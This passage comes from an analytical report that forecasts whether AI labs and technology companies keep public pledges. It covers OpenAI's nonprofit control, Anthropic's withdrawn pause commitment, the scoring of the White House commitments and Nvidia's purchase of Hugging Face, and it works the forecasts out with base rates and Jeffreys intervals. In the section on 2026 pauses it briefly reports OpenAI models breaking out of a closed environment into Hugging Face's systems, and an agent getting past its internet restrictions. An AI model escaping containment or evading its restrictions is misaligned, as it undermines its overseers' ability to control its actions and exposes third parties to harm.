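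OpenAI made two firmer promises about its for-profit company. It capped returns, at 100 times the investment for the first backers, with any excess going to the nonprofit, and it said the nonprofit's board would stay in control. In 2024 it proposed a new structure that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Former employees and charities asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to block the plan, Fortune (2025) reported, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge.

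OpenAI dropped its cap on investor returns in October 2025, six and a half years after promising it, when it turned the company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. A lenient coder could record the pledge as *amended*, because OpenAI is not known to have paid any investor more than the cap allowed.

Both attorneys general obtained commitments in return for not objecting. These are binding, so they belong with the merger commitments and not in the table. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI also agreed with the California Department of Justice (2025) that a San Francisco court would settle disputes and that OpenAI could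 not end the agreement alone.

The agreement has gaps. The nonprofit keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its own board may give up. It must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or mission, but the agreement does not give the state a veto. An early check on compliance will come in late October 2026, the deadline for having at least two nonprofit directors, including the chair of the safety committee, who do not sit on the company's board.

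The critic Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because nobody has seen it impose its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of the directors who had voted against him left. That episode supports Weissman's view more than it refutes it. Still, OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would hold control and did not say how it would use that control, so the pledge is coded *kept*. As with the NATS software project, an outside body had the power to object when the company wanted to change course.

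In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusual pledge to stop competing with and start helping any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. Under the California agreement, OpenAI must keep publishing the charter. The pledge may never be tested, because OpenAI would decide which rivals qualify.

### Promises at xAI and Google

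Elon Musk's xAI registered in Nevada as a benefit corporation in 2023, which obliged it to publish a yearly report on its public impact, according to The Decoder. xAI dropped that status in May 2024, while Musk was in a lawsuit with OpenAI (MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, citing CNBC). Few people noticed, and a year later Fortune still listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen the form. xAI's stated purpose, a "material positive impact on society and the environment", was too vague to breach, so the pledge is best classed as *amended*.

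In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety policy and said a revised version would follow within three months. It did not publish that version until August. The delay probably did little harm, but a missed date counts as a breach under this report's rules.

Google published its AI principles in June 2018 after staff protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. It pledged not to pursue weapons or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. In February 2025 it removed that section, and two executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments on national security. Google is not known to have built such a weapon, so it has withdrawn the pledge without clearly breaking it. The evidence is limited, however, because much military work is secret.

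DeepMind, a British AI lab, reportedly made an ethics board a condition of its sale to Google in 2014. Google never named the board's members, and neither company published the terms. DeepMind's staff may well have had a firm assurance, but outsiders can't check exactly what Google promised.

### Computing power and advertising

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to study how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised this work 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years. Ten months later both of the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". People familiar with the team told Fortune in 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power.

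*Broken* is the best code for this pledge, but it is the least certain one in the table. The pledge's four years don't end until July 2027. OpenAI's computing power has grown so much that a fifth of its 2023 total must now be a small share of what it has, and other safety teams may already have used that amount. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the figures.

Altman's remarks on advertising are easier to code. He told an audience at Harvard in May 2024 that he found the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" and thought of advertising as a last resort. This left the option open, so it was not a pledge. OpenAI did make pledges when it announced advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, including that advertisers would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would not sell users' data to them.

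The next month Anthropic said that its chatbot, Claude, would remain free of advertising, and that it would explain its reasons if it reconsidered. WhatsApp kept a similar promise for eleven years before breaking it, so eight months of compliance is almost no evidence that Anthropic will keep its own.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of safeguards for increasingly dangerous models, and Anthropic wrote that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the safeguards (PC Gamer). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

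Anthropic kept the pledge in its main test. In May 2025 it introduced the stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for its newest models, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. But that same month it narrowed the security standard for those models to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that such theft would not much affect the risk. It may have been right, but a pledge is weaker if a company can change the standard just before it applies.

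Other slips and changes were smaller. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its page of policy updates that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of others. In March 2025 it also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level before building models at the level below.

#### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without the general commitment to pause. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

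- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick biology tests, but slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and newer models appeared before those studies ended.
- Governments had acted slowly on safety, and politics had shifted towards competition and growth.
- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which judged protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

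Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead" (Semafor).

The first and third reasons rest on things Anthropic learned by trying. The argument about competitors is a less convincing reason to change course, because anyone could have foreseen in 2023 that rivals might not stop. A lab that keeps a promise to pause loses the most when rivals keep going, which is also when outsiders would most want the lab to keep it. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders therefore think Anthropic broke its word.

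The pledge is better coded as *amended*, because Anthropic withdrew it before clearly building a model that the old policy would have stopped. The margin was narrow, since two weeks earlier the company had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Nobody outside the company can now tell whether a later model would have triggered a pause.

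Anthropic retained a narrower promise to delay a "highly capable" model in two cases. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but it will delay only while it believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up progress in the field. Anthropic has revised that definition twice since February. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

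### Pauses in 2026

OpenAI made its safety pledge depend on what rivals did ten months before Anthropic did the same. In December 2023, OpenAI had said it would not release models that remained high-risk after safeguards. In April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It is not known to have used that exception.

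OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless both stopped some work in 2026. In July, OpenAI models that should have stayed in a closed environment broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models (The Straits Times, "Nvidia pays $16.4b for Hugging Face"). OpenAI reported in "Path to Astra" (September 2026) that it then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI halted further work after an agent got past its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India.

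These pauses delayed the labs in a close race, so they are some evidence of restraint. But they followed accidents, and most lasted only weeks. They show that a lab will sometimes stop when its managers think it should, which is easier than stopping because a rule written three years earlier requires it.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded all sixteen companies.

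Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had hired outsiders to attack its models in search of flaws, and looked for answers in the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. Researchers who judged election pledges agreed more often. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague wording.

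| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 50–53% | IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 37–43% | Adobe, Cohere, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The average score was about 53 percent, but companies may have kept more of their commitments than this suggests. A company scored zero on a question if the researchers found no public proof, and most of the commitments did not require it to publish any. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with an average of 17 percent and eleven companies at zero. (Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9 percent, but only the lower figure matches the individual scores.) Some companies may have good security and prefer not to describe it.

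Other scores are too generous. Companies that made no image or audio models got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound, which helped lift the average labelling score to 92 percent. The average was 84 percent among the eight companies that did make such models. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two charities, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

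Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk named in the commitments, and only they had agreements to share non-public information with the government. The first seven signatories had an average score of 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the next eight. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices already matched the commitments better. If so, the high scores partly reflect which companies signed first. Takeover promises have a similar selection problem, because buyers choose which ones to make binding. The researchers had no scores from before July 2023, so they could not test whether signing changed the companies' practices.

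Nobody seems to have repeated the exercise with later evidence. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, graded leading labs twice in 2025 and gave none of them better than a C+, but it graded their safety practices in general, including ones the labs had not promised.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. More than 18 million people use the site to share AI models and data, and many of them run their models on chips made by Nvidia's competitors. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive promised that the site would "remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem" (Huang, 2026). He said users would choose their own models, cloud services and hardware, and that "NVIDIA compute will not be required".

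That last sentence is precise enough to check, but Huang gave no end date and named nobody who could enforce the promise. The promise is *untested* because Nvidia has only just agreed to the purchase. The Indian Express expects competition authorities in the United States and Europe to examine the deal (*Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*, 2026), and they could turn parts of the pledge into binding conditions.

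Hugging Face co-founder Clem Delangue told CNBC that the goal was an "independently neutral platform within the Nvidia team", The Straits Times reported. Huang did not promise that Hugging Face would run itself. Delangue has also called the concentration of power the biggest risk in AI (HotHardware's *It's Official*), so his staff and users are likely to hold him to his stated goal.

Microsoft has so far kept a similar promise about GitHub, but Nvidia has a stronger conflict of interest because its main business is selling some of the hardware that Hugging Face's users choose between. The Indian Express reports that some commenters worry Nvidia could make models on the site run fastest on its own chips, which would not contradict anything in Huang's post. Britain's competition authority worried about similar loopholes when Nvidia bid for Arm.

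Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep Hugging Face neutral. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, said the company was "incentivized and motivated to keep this open and neutral", because developers will only come if they trust the site (Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*). IBM has a similar reason to keep Red Hat neutral. Nvidia's reason would weaken if rival chips began to take many of its customers.

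Nvidia made a smaller promise of this kind in December 2025, when it bought SchedMD and said that the company's Slurm software would stay open source (TechRadar's *“Open innovation is the foundation of AI progress” says Jensen Huang*). Slurm shares out work among the machines in a large computing centre. Ten months later, Nvidia appears to have kept the promise. If it changed the terms, Slurm's users could develop their own version from the existing open-source code, as Amazon did with Elasticsearch.

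## Turning the cases into a forecast for AI labs

A forecaster can estimate how long the labs' newest pledges will last by starting from how similar promises have fared and adjusting for the differences. The table lists the rates from the earlier sections, with empty cells where the evidence gives no figure.

| Reference class | Cases | Kept at 5 years | Kept at 10 years | Quality of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
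| Unenforced pledges at large technology acquisitions | 10 | 80% | 38% | Chosen by a rule, but few, and coders could dispute the results |
| Products bought by five technology giants | 298 | | | Large sample, but no record of pledges; 33% still on offer after 3 to 10 years |
| Binding promises by buyers | 7 | 100% | | Well-known deals; four had five-year terms |
| Founding pledges without a change of owner | 8 | | | Four broken, but some are on the list because they failed |
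| B Corp certificates | thousands | 42–56% | 17–31% | Large register, but letting a certificate lapse breaks no promise |
| Company emissions targets ending in 2020 | 1,041 | | | 61–88% met, depending on how one counts silent firms |
| Best-known pledges by AI labs and Nvidia | 15 | | | Hand-picked; almost half are under three years old |

Averaging these rates would be a mistake, because a closed product, a lapsed certificate and a broken promise are different events. A forecaster has to choose one kind of event to base the forecast on and justify that choice.

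### Small counts

The first row is the closest match to most of the labs' pledges, but it has only ten cases. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, compared ways of estimating a rate from a limited number of cases. For 40 cases or fewer they recommend either of two methods, which give similar results. One of them, the Jeffreys method, starts as if we had already seen half a kept pledge and half a broken one. If companies kept *k* pledges out of *n*, the estimated rate is

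(*k* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1)

Three pledges kept out of ten gives 3.5 / 11, or 32 percent, close to the raw 30 percent. The extra half-cases matter more when every case came out the same way. Seven kept out of seven gives 7.5 / 8, or 94 percent, which is more sensible than concluding that such pledges never fail.

The method also gives a range. It describes the possible rates with a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on *k* + 0.5 and *n* − *k* + 0.5, and cuts off the lowest and highest 2.5 percent. For three out of ten, the 95 percent interval runs from 9 to 61 percent, so such promises might fail most of the time or succeed more often than not. The interval is still wide with three times as much evidence, running from 16 to 48 percent for nine out of thirty.

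| Evidence | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 acquisition pledges at five years | 77% | 50–96% |
| 3 of 8 acquisition pledges at ten years | 39% | 12–71% |
| 7 of 7 binding promises at five years | 94% | 71–100% |

The interval of 9 to 76 percent given earlier for three out of eight came from an older method that Brown and colleagues consider too cautious, meaning its intervals are wider than necessary. The common textbook formula can give intervals that are too narrow. For seven out of seven, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that seven cases leave no uncertainty.

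These intervals allow only for chance, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### What past cases are good for

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, distinguished what we know about a particular case from what we know about the outcomes of similar cases. They thought neglecting the second was perhaps the main error in intuitive forecasts. A builder, for example, finishes on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or unusual weather. Each is unlikely, but there may be a good chance that at least one will occur. Similarly, a cash shortage, a new chief executive or a stronger competitor could each end a pledge. If there are five independent threats, each with a 5 percent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is 23 percent.

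*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's own experience of this error. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members guessed they would need 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's expert how long similar teams had taken. He recalled that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

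Kahneman and Tversky claimed only that forecasting from past outcomes gives some protection against completely unrealistic predictions. Flyvbjerg adds that a forecast based on precedent can miss unprecedented events, and that comparable cases are hard to find for unfamiliar technologies. Past cases are therefore a better guide to whether a lab will keep refusing advertising money than to whether it will stop training a dangerous model, because many companies have had to make the decision about advertising.

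Kahneman and Tversky also recommend keeping a forecast close to the average for similar cases when personal impressions have been a poor guide. This advice applies to impressions of founders' sincerity. WhatsApp's founders seem to have meant their promises, but most were still broken.

### A forecast for Anthropic's advertising promise

On 4 February 2026, Anthropic promised that its chatbot "will remain ad-free". The forecast is the chance that Anthropic will keep this promise for five years, through 4 February 2031.

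Anthropic's promise in *Claude is a space to think* is specific enough to check. It rules out sponsored links beside conversations, answers influenced by advertisers, and product placements that users did not ask for. Any of these would break the promise, even if Anthropic announced and explained the change first. Helping users buy things when they ask would not, because the post says Anthropic plans to do that.

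#### The starting rate

The ten acquisition pledges are the best available reference class for AI labs' pledges. They were also public promises by technology companies that nobody could enforce, and they were selected by a rule. Founding pledges are closer in one respect, since nobody has bought Anthropic, but those cases give no usable rate. An estimated 77 percent of acquisition pledges last five years, which corresponds to 5 percent of the remaining pledges ending each year.

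#### New capital and the share offering

Anthropic published the prospectus for its first public share sale on 26 October 2026. Its revenue was about $16.3 billion in the first half of the year (Saini and Wang, *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, 2026). Most of its income comes from customers who pay by usage, and *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that the company expects this to continue for the foreseeable future. It also had $131 billion on hand (thezvi, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). So Anthropic does not need advertising now, whereas WhatsApp had given up its only fee before its promises began to fail.

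But Anthropic has also committed to enormous spending. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) adds up its named contracts for computing power to roughly $637 billion, while thezvi puts all such commitments at about $800 billion. The company warns in the prospectus that it may need more financing "sooner than expected". If revenue growth slowed, showing ads to people who use Claude for free would be an obvious source of money.

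The earlier cases give some reason to expect more risk after a share offering. Facebook, MongoDB, HashiCorp, Elastic and Etsy all dropped a commitment or tightened a licence within three years of going public. They don't show how much the risk rises, so doubling the exit rate for three years is a guess. The calculation is then two years at 5 percent and three at 10 percent:

0.95² × 0.90³ = 0.66

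This adjustment also covers the need for capital, since Anthropic plans to raise much of it through the offering. A separate adjustment for capital would penalise the company twice for the same pressure.

#### Control and enforcement

Anthropic's founders will keep control of the company, but this does not change the estimate, because founder control helps only for as long as the founders want to keep the promise. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the seven founders will jointly hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake will elect most of the directors. New shareholders therefore could not force the company to carry advertising, whereas Etsy's shareholders could have refused its change of legal form. But Facebook broke several promises while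 Mark Zuckerberg, who had made some of them himself, was still in charge.

Nor does the lack of enforcement. The acquisition pledges were equally unenforceable, so the starting rate already reflects this.

#### The result

In the central forecast, the promise has about a two-in-three chance of lasting five years. Repeating the calculation with the two ends of the starting interval, 50 and 96 percent, gives a range of 31 to 93 percent.

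The sample size matters more than the guess about the share offering. The central figure would be 77 percent with no adjustment and 55 percent with a tripled exit rate, both well inside the range. The nearly nine months that have passed without advertising add only two or three percentage points.

Although the range is wide, it supports neither users who treat the promise as a guarantee nor critics who assume that advertising will arrive within five years. The forecast can't be extended to ten years, because the acquisition pledges failed much more often in their second five years than in their first.

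### A forecast for a dated, binding promise

Suppose a competition authority approves Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face on the condition that, for five years, Nvidia not require users to run models on its chips. The most similar cases are the seven binding promises, none of which had a known breach in its first five years. The estimated chance that Nvidia would keep the condition for all five years is 94 percent, with an interval from 71 to 100 percent.

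That figure is probably a little high. Live Nation, which is not among the seven, repeatedly broke a condition of its merger with Ticketmaster. If its first breach came within five years, adding it would make the count seven out of eight, for an estimate of 83 percent and an interval from 55 to 99 percent. A fair forecast is between 80 and 95 percent.

The forecast here needs no adjustment for a share offering or a need for capital. Arm met its hiring target while SoftBank was trying to sell it, and no company in the group broke a binding promise because of money troubles.

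The high figure applies only to the exact words of the condition and only until the term ends.

### How well the method fits the labs' record

Four of the labs' tested pledges are at least five years old: Google's on weapons, OpenAI's on investors' returns and on nonprofit control, and Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. All four were intact after five years. At the starting rate of 77 percent, we would expect about three, so the fit is good for such a small sample. The two that required a company to give up money, Google's pledge and OpenAI's limit on returns, both ended in their seventh year, which also fits the acquisition record.

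The method does much worse on pledges made in 2023. OpenAI's promises on computing power and on high-risk models, Anthropic's promise to pause and xAI's benefit corporation status all ended within two and a half years. At an exit rate of 5 percent a year, each had a 12 percent chance of ending that soon. If the four were independent, the chance of all of them ending that soon was about 1 in 5,000.

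Much of this miss comes from the difference between breaking a pledge and withdrawing it. The acquisition count recorded only breaches, and on the main coding only one of the four pledges, the promise about computing power, was broken, which is unsurprising. The companies withdrew or narrowed the other three, in xAI's case without announcing it, but had not clearly done anything those pledges ruled out. A stricter coder would also call the withdrawals by xAI and Anthropic breaches, and the method would then be wrong even if only breaches counted.

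A forecast that a company will not break a pledge can therefore be right even if the company withdraws the pledge, which would disappoint people who wanted it to stay in place. For example, Anthropic could withdraw its advertising promise in 2029 and run no advertisements until 2032. The chance that it neither breaks nor withdraws the promise in five years must be lower than two in three, but we can't tell from the acquisition cases how much lower.

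There is little evidence yet for testing the forecast for binding promises. OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general are only about a year old. xAI missed its deadline for a safety policy, which is a reason to apply the high figure cautiously. That promise had a date, but nobody could enforce it.

### Objections

#### One pledge belongs to many classes

Anthropic's promise is an unenforced pledge by a technology company, a promise about advertising, a commitment by a public benefit corporation, and a statement made soon after a rival had chosen the opposite course. Each description suggests a different set of past cases and a different rate of kept pledges, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem.

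Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that forecasters can't escape the problem by relying on judgement instead of counting cases, because versions of it affect the other main accounts of probability, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief. Someone who forecasts from judgement still has to decide which features of the pledge matter.

No comparison group is perfect. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a publisher predicting the sales of a new book. Books by the same author are the most natural comparison, but there may be too few of them to show the full range of possible sales. The average for all hardcover novels is reliable, but those novels may have too little in common with the new book.

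Trying several reference classes shows how far the forecast moves. If WhatsApp's row used its advertising promise instead of its independence promise, nine of the ten acquisition pledges would have lasted five years, and the starting estimate would rise from 77 to 86 percent. The B Corp figures would lower it to about 50 percent. Both estimates are within the range already given, so the choice of class affects the forecast without overturning the conclusion. The forecast should still name its class so that readers who prefer another can redo the calculation.

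#### Famous failures are over-counted

The rule for including acquisitions did not depend on whether pledges were kept, but the search relied on press coverage, which may have favoured broken promises. If the search missed ten deals and the buyers kept their pledges for five years in all of them, the count would be 18 out of 20 and the estimate 88 percent.

Researchers can also miss failures. *Silent Revision* (2026) tracks changes that AI developers made to their safety frameworks without fully disclosing them. In one case, Anthropic removed a commitment to delete model weights. It announced that it was replacing hard unilateral commitments in general, but did not mention that one. A forecaster who relied on announcements or news stories would have missed the change. Nobody knows which of the two errors is larger, which is another reason to keep the range wide.

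#### Breaking a safety pledge may harm the lab itself

An owner that adds advertising to a messaging app makes money, while the harm falls on its users. A lab that neglects safety may itself be harmed by a resulting accident, so it should have more reason to keep its safety pledges. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused profitable work in 2026 after their own models caused trouble, which supports this to some extent.

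But a lab bears only part of the harm from an accident, while it keeps most of the benefit of releasing a model early. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that competition also puts pressure on every lab's commitments over time, because rivals can avoid spending on safety. The record so far is consistent with this. Of the five safety pledges in the AI table that companies have had to act on, only Anthropic's recent promise of sabotage reports still stands. The objection is therefore right that safety pledges need their own forecast, but it should probably be lower than the one for advertising.

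#### Labs face more public scrutiny

Scrutiny can help hold companies to their pledges. Criticism seems to have delayed advertising on WhatsApp by five years, and former employees and charities helped persuade OpenAI to leave its nonprofit in charge. In Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, the six highest scores all went to members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers. These companies are among the most closely watched in the field, although they are also among the richest and publish the most about safety.

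Scrutiny is less useful when outsiders cannot see what a company does. Nobody set up a way to monitor the White House commitments, and Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a progress report six months after making such promises. The advertising pledge is easier to check, since millions of users would notice an advertisement on the first day. Scrutiny is a reason for more confidence in visible promises like this one, but not in promises about computing power or internal security.

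#### A lab may have good reasons to drop a pledge

Some policy changes are improvements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks and found that some changes made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. It also acknowledges that a company may have learned that its first commitments were badly designed, or may have changed only its public documents and not its practice. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company is correcting a mistake or backing away from a commitment.

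The forecast is about whether a lab's pledges will last, which people need to know if they joined or supported the lab because of them. Elastic, Google and OpenAI all had reasons for changing course, and some of those reasons were sound. A good reason affects how much blame a company deserves, but people who relied on the pledge lose its protection either way.

The objection is stronger if the forecast is about safety itself. A lab could replace a clumsy rule with a better one that leaves everyone safer, and the change would still count as a failure under this method. Predicting how safely a lab will behave requires evidence about its conduct as well as its promises.
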